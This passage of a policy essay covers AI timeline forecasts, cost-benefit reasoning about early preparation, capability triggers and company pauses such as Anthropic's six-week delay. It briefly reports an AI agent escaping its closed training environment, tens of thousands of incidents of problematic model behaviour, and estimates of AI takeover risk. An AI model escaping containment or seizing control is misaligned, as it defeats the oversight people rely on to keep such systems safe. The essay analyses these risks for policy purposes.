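The paper also describes such an explosion as far from certain, since computing shortages, slow training runs or diminishing returns could prevent it. This uncertainty makes the paper a poor fire alarm, though probably a better forecast. It calls on governments to prepare anyway, because they would have little time to do so if an explosion happened.

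Olson adds that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their models had acted in ways that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Most aren't known to have caused real-world harm. As Gwern would expect, people can interpret these incidents as many warnings or as evidence that the problem is manageable.

Christiano's warning in November was the most specific. He now heads the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and had recently joined OpenAI's board, though he spoke as a private citizen. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if companies don't slow down, and says the risk of an AI takeover in that year is nearer to 10% than to 1%. He wants companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. *OpenAI board member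 puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as saying, "I think they should stop that right now."

Less than five years earlier, Christiano had given transformative AI a 25% chance of arriving by 2040. He had also expected world output to double over a four-year period first, as a visible warning. Output is not growing nearly that fast, so if superintelligence does arrive within the year, it will arrive without that warning.

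On 27 November, Patel released *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a conversation between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind (Patel, 2026). Erdil doubts that AI can improve itself very far with a fixed supply of chips and data. He puts the chance that software alone will produce an explosion of progress in the next three years at 10 to 20%, while Kokotajlo puts it at more than 50%.

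The positions that these people took in November concern different events:

| Who | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Superintelligence within a year, if companies don't slow down | About one in three |
| Kokotajlo | Full automation of AI research in 2027 | Slightly more likely than not |
| Mowshowitz | An AI that can take over AI research in 2027 | Under 50%, but not far under |
| Patel | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
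| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

Patel had planned a debate, but Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed more than he expected. Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion before the end of 2029 at 10 to 20%, and both thought even those odds were high enough to require a real plan. Although they partly agreed about the odds, they disagreed about what to do, because Erdil still thought it was too early to pause.

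Many people reject all of these dates except perhaps the last. Patel answers them in the episode *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026). It begins with a reader called Jim, who asked whether Patel had a real job in which he used AI all day, because Jim did and saw nothing of the kind. Jim may well be right about his own work, but METR's visit to Anthropic showed that AI can speed up research at one company well before most people notice a change in their jobs.

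### An alarm, or a gradual change of opinion

None of this is a fire alarm in Yudkowsky's sense, because there is no sign that everyone accepts as evidence that AGI is near. The 100 million people who saw Coxon's posts could guess that millions of others had seen them too. That may have made an insider's fear common knowledge, but it couldn't make it common knowledge that he was right.

The weaker version of the social claim, that no sign will let people act without fear of looking foolish, is harder to defend, at least among AI researchers. A member of OpenAI's board can say in public that AI may take over within a year, and Anthropic's head of alignment science can agree with a colleague who has just quit in protest. Companies have begun to discuss slowing down, which would have been hard to imagine in 2017. Some embarrassment remains. Patel called his forecast "a wild claim", and the mathematician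 Olle Häggström titled his post *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026).

Grace's description fits these events better. Evidence accumulated, a few people spoke early, and each made it easier for others to follow. But the change was gradual only until about August, and then many people moved their forecasts by years within three months. Achievements also contributed less to the change than either Grace or Yudkowsky might have expected. The olympiad medal changed few minds. The proofs changed Patel's mind, but the largest revisions in November followed METR's measurement of how quickly one company was improving its models.

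Such a shift can also make opinion look better supported than it is. Patel cited METR's report and thanked Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, for working with him on the essay. Häggström shortened his timeline further after hearing Christiano on Patel's podcast. Mowshowitz thinks the revisions are in the right direction but worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as expected rather than only possible. Several of these forecasts rest partly on the same few measurements and would probably all move later if METR's estimate proved much too high.

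## The costs of acting too early and too late

People who roughly agree about the odds, as Erdil and Kokotajlo did, can still disagree about the downsides of early action and how much good it does. A short calculation separates these questions.

Suppose a government is deciding whether to set up a team to test AI models for dangerous abilities now or later. Starting now costs C more than starting later, and is worth it if

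p × r × D > C.

Here p is the chance that AGI arrives before work started later could be finished, D is the loss if it arrives and nobody is prepared, and r is the share of that loss averted by starting early. If p is 5% and D is $1,000 billion, the expected loss is $50 billion. If r is 10%, the government should pay up to $5 billion extra to start now.

C is usually much less than the full price of the work. If the government would spend $1 billion to set up the team in any year, and money earns 5% a year, setting it up ten years early costs about $390 million more, plus the team's running costs for those ten years.

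### Which number people dispute

Etzioni disputed p when he made the comparison with Pascal's wager. But 5% is not especially high, since Davidson estimated an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 before he considered any recent progress. Ng mainly disputed r. If nobody can do useful work yet, r is zero, and even a disaster that was certain to happen would not justify spending anything now. Narayanan and Kapoor dispute D, because they expect no single moment at which a lack of preparation becomes catastrophic.

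Yudkowsky and Irving think that everyone might die. If D is that large, p × r × D will exceed almost any cost, however small p and r are. But r can be negative, because a bad law might increase the danger. Suppose a law has a 60% chance of averting a tenth of the loss and a 40% chance of adding a tenth. Its r is then 2%, and if the odds were reversed, r would be −2%. A very large D makes it more important to know whether r is positive or negative, and people who want to act early often say little about that.

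C is also in dispute. Sarma and colleagues set out a common argument that preparing too late is worse than preparing too early. If AI transforms the world in the early 2030s and nobody is ready, the harm could be severe. If that happens only in 2050, a government that prepared in the 2020s will have paid early for testing, monitoring and expertise it can still use.

Sarma and colleagues also give the case against this argument for precaution. Rules can favor big companies that can afford to comply, concentrate power in a few laboratories by restricting open-source models, and hinder people who use AI for defense. They can also discourage research, and "one cannot count the innovations that were never pursued". These harms are easy to overlook because they are spread out and come later. Sarma and colleagues add that, taken to extremes, the argument can justify almost any amount of precaution.

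The calculation somewhat limits how much spending can be justified, because each additional precaution is worth no more than the loss it would avert. If a second testing team would avert only another 1% of the loss, it is worth at most $500 million. But nobody has measured r, the share of the loss averted, for any of these precautions, so people who want more spending can still choose a value that supports it.

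### What waiting can teach

Waiting may also improve the work. Suppose a foundation can spend its money only once. If it spends now, it averts a share r of the loss whenever AGI arrives. If it waits, it averts nothing should AGI arrive too soon, but a larger share, R, should AGI arrive later. Leaving aside the difference in cost, it should wait if

(1 − p) × R > r.

With p at 5% and r at 10%, R has to be only a little over 10.5%, so a slight improvement in what people know is enough to justify waiting. With p at 50%, R has to be above 20%, so later work must be more than twice as good. Ng's conclusion was therefore reasonable for someone who thought AGI was centuries away, but someone who sees a 50% chance that AGI will arrive before later work could be finished needs a much better reason to wait.

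Most preparation is less final than this. A government can hire testers now and retrain them when the technology changes, and what they learn in the first few years should improve their later work. A law that is hard to repeal is more like the foundation's single grant. If, as Irving worries, the crucial evidence comes only from systems already beyond human ability, R may not rise much before it is too late to use it.

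Sarma and colleagues make a similar distinction. They recommend building technical expertise, the ability to evaluate models, and forums for international coordination, regardless of whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050. Officials who impose strict safety requirements in the near term are assuming short timelines, while those who wait to see what happens to jobs are assuming longer ones. Sarma and colleagues want both to state their assumption.

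### Lead time

Suppose preparation takes six years and the clearest sign of AGI comes two years before AGI itself. A government that waits for the sign will need four more years to prepare when AGI arrives, even if the sign is perfectly reliable and everyone acts on it the same day.

Help for displaced workers, for example, may come too late if a government waits to see layoffs in its statistics before preparing it. Sarma and colleagues point out that expanding unemployment insurance, building retraining programs and making benefits portable between jobs all require years of legislation and administration. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, a talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello to another tree.

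The notice may be far shorter than two years. METR's assessment of Anthropic, which persuaded more forecasters than any other recent sign, came out on 5 November 2026. Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, two to fourteen months later. Even with fourteen months' notice, preparations that take six years would finish almost five years late.

A government can reduce the shortfall by starting the slow parts early. Suppose four of the six years go to passing a law, hiring inspectors and building a secure place for them to work, and the last two to writing detailed rules for whatever systems exist by then. The government could do the first four years' work now and wait for the sign before writing the rules. It would finish on time if the sign came at least two years before AGI, and it would avoid writing rules for systems that nobody had built.

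### Choosing a trigger in advance

People who disagree about timelines can compromise by agreeing now on an event that will make them act later. As Grace argued about fire alarms, someone who commits in advance doesn't look frightened when they act. Committing in advance also makes it harder to decide afterwards that the event meant nothing, as people did with Go. The agreement has to specify which event counts, who decides that it has happened, and what people must then do.

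An earlier trigger gives more notice but also more false alarms, so the response to it should cause little disruption. A false-alarm rate of nine in ten might be acceptable if each alarm leads only to a month-long review, but not if each halts an industry.

Sarma and colleagues say that people who assume longer timelines should revise their assumptions when, for example, AI can complete multiweek software projects on its own or has substantially automated more than half of AI research.

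**Multiweek software projects.** Sarma and colleagues don't say how often AI must complete these projects to meet this trigger. In November 2026, METR's time horizon for the best models was about one work week, and at the recent pace it would double to two weeks around March 2027. A model with a one-week horizon should already finish some two-week projects, though fewer than half. AI has therefore probably met the trigger if one success is enough, but not if it has to succeed half the time.

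**Half of AI research.** The best public figure covers only Anthropic, which says that Claude leads more than 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. On that figure the trigger has not been met, although "substantially automated" could also cover work that Claude mostly does while a person leads. If Claude's share keeps rising by the same number of percentage points each month, it will pass half by about August 2027. Lifland and colleagues extrapolated Anthropic's automation data and projected a superhuman AI researcher in late 2027, only a few months later. This trigger could therefore be accurate and still give too little notice for measures that take more than a few months.

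Nobody is assigned to decide whether either trigger has been met, either, and the only response to them is to reconsider. This is partly deliberate. Sarma and colleagues warn against treating such indicators as trip wires that automatically set off a response, because thresholds are hard to specify, people will dispute them, and the right response depends on circumstances. They observe that AI has already passed professional examinations and saturated tests that were supposed to last for years, and that policy did not change dramatically after any one of these.

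Their observation supports trip wires at least as well as it counts against them. No government had said in advance what it would do when AI passed a bar exam, so it isn't surprising that none did anything in particular. Their point about specifying thresholds is stronger, and their own work illustrates it. In one table they describe the best models in early 2026 as well below expert level on novel tasks such as the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, but in another chapter they report that a Google model had scored roughly 85% on those puzzles.

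### Thresholds inside companies

The leading AI companies' safety frameworks require stronger protections once a model reaches a named dangerous ability. Sarma and colleagues explain that the trigger is ability rather than release because a model that can help someone design a pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists. Thieves or employees could use it before any customer does.

These triggers have consequences, but the company usually decides whether it has reached them. If outsiders conclude that it has, their judgment may not oblige anyone to act, as METR's disagreement with Anthropic over automated research shows.

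A company also has reason to skip precautions that would benefit society as a whole. Suppose a precaution costs the company $3 billion and averts an expected loss of $5 billion. Society should want the precaution, but if the company would suffer only a tenth of the loss, it would be spending $3 billion to save itself $500 million.

Legal liability can make companies bear more of the loss. Anthropic's chief executive argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that AI companies should remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with every AI law. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, but thinks liability is not enough on its own because "the incentives do not line up". One problem is that courts cannot collect more than a company owns, and they may not survive the worst disasters.

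### A limit on prediction

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, proposed limits on how much more capable than people superintelligence becomes. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that companies would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do, and the limits could loosen as safety methods and people's own abilities improved.

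Altman and Brockman suggest measuring progress by perplexity, which they call their "closest approximation of model IQ". Perplexity is pretraining loss on another scale. A model that typically gives the right piece of text a 50% probability has a perplexity of 2 (one divided by the probability), as if it were always choosing between two equally likely pieces.

The proposal has a unit of measurement, perplexity, but Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen if one didn't. They also want limits relative to people, but a score for predicting text doesn't show how far a model exceeds people at anything else, so somebody would have to decide which perplexity corresponds to a dangerous lead.

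Altman and Brockman want shared rules so that careful companies don't fall behind. They say that OpenAI paused work on its strongest models in September after an AI agent escaped its closed training environment, and that this had "a real competitive cost". The pause shows that a company can stop on its own for a while, but OpenAI stopped only after an incident, and a measured limit is supposed to take effect before one happens.

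OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed limits based on loss when he published the company's record in November. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), where he published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. He considers loss an excellent research tool because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he thinks it has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

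Pretraining loss doesn't measure what models learn from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that teaches them, among other things, to solve science problems and write code. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. A limit on loss would have applied equally to both. Lorica reports that Anthropic worries a limit on pretraining would give companies a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. Companies held at a limit could also spend the time finding better ways to train, and might then advance faster once the limit loosened.

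A company close to the limit might also try to game the measure by making its model seem worse at prediction than it is. For example, it could train the model on less of the kind of text that the inspectors use, then add the missing text later.

These are good objections to using loss alone. But on Kaplan's account, Pachocki proposed combining it with other measurements, which could include tests of the finished model. Loss also has an advantage over the usual alternative of limiting training computation. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee who doubts that perplexity is exactly the right measure but thinks it is much better than computation, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computation more efficiently. If a company learned to train the same model with half the chips, the model would count half as much toward a limit on computation, but a limit on loss would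 be as strict as before.

In the version Kaplan describes, each company would adopt the common limits individually and promise not to cross one until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a milestone. A company could then judge both its own loss and its own readiness, unless outsiders checked them.

### Six weeks at Anthropic

In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should improve AI's capabilities more slowly so that "risk prevention has time to keep up". Slowing down is another answer to the problem of lead time, because a government or company that cannot prepare faster can still try to delay AGI.

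In November he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, mainly to improve its security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. The company had decided that the next generation required "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before doing capabilities research with any new model that "advances the frontier". He suggests that the law start with a wait of 60 to 90 days.

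In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimated the effects with the AI Futures Project's model. The figures for waiting periods assume that companies keep to them the whole time AI is taking over AI research.

| Slowdown | What it delays | Median delay |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining starts six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
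| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months |

All of these estimates are very uncertain, and Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect of the pretraining delay. The six-week delay has an effect of only two or three days, probably because Anthropic's other research continues, so a training run that starts in January can use better methods than one that started in November. A waiting period does more because it slows the loop in which each model helps to build the next.

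However, two or three days may undervalue what Anthropic did. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company is also moving more than 100 technical employees from frontier work to safety projects. If 100 people stay for only six weeks, they will do about twelve person-years of work. In the calculation, the delay barely changes p, but the staff could raise r.

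Outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up by pausing. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one reader asked whether the company might have finished pretraining some models and moved its chips to later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another thought that an employee would expose a fake pause. The independent evaluators now working inside Anthropic could presumably check this if their agreement allows it.

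Anthropic also decides when the delay ends. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company would postpone the training again if necessary. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are seldom more than a few months apart. Such a close race is also a reason to expect pressure to start on time. He wants the law to let the government block a model's release, or even its training and use inside a company, if it presents an unacceptable risk to the public. Someone outside the company would then judge whether the alarm had gone off, and a definite consequence would follow if it had.

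Lifland supports giving the government this power, though he expects officials to face disputed judgment calls that the current science of risk assessment can't settle. To slow AI down, he would rather cap the computation that companies use for AI research than block models that reach certain abilities without enough safety. Officials can count chips without first agreeing on how dangerous a model is. A waiting period has some of the same advantage, because it applies to every significantly better model, whether or not anyone has shown that AGI is near.

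Lifland and Amodei disagree most about how much time is needed to prepare. Amodei thinks companies can make the risks very small if they build AI carefully and somewhat more slowly. He considers a halt neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. Lifland thinks making the risks that small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wants companies to pause as soon as possible while governments try to negotiate an international agreement. If he is right, even a 90-day waiting period would provide only a small part of the time needed.
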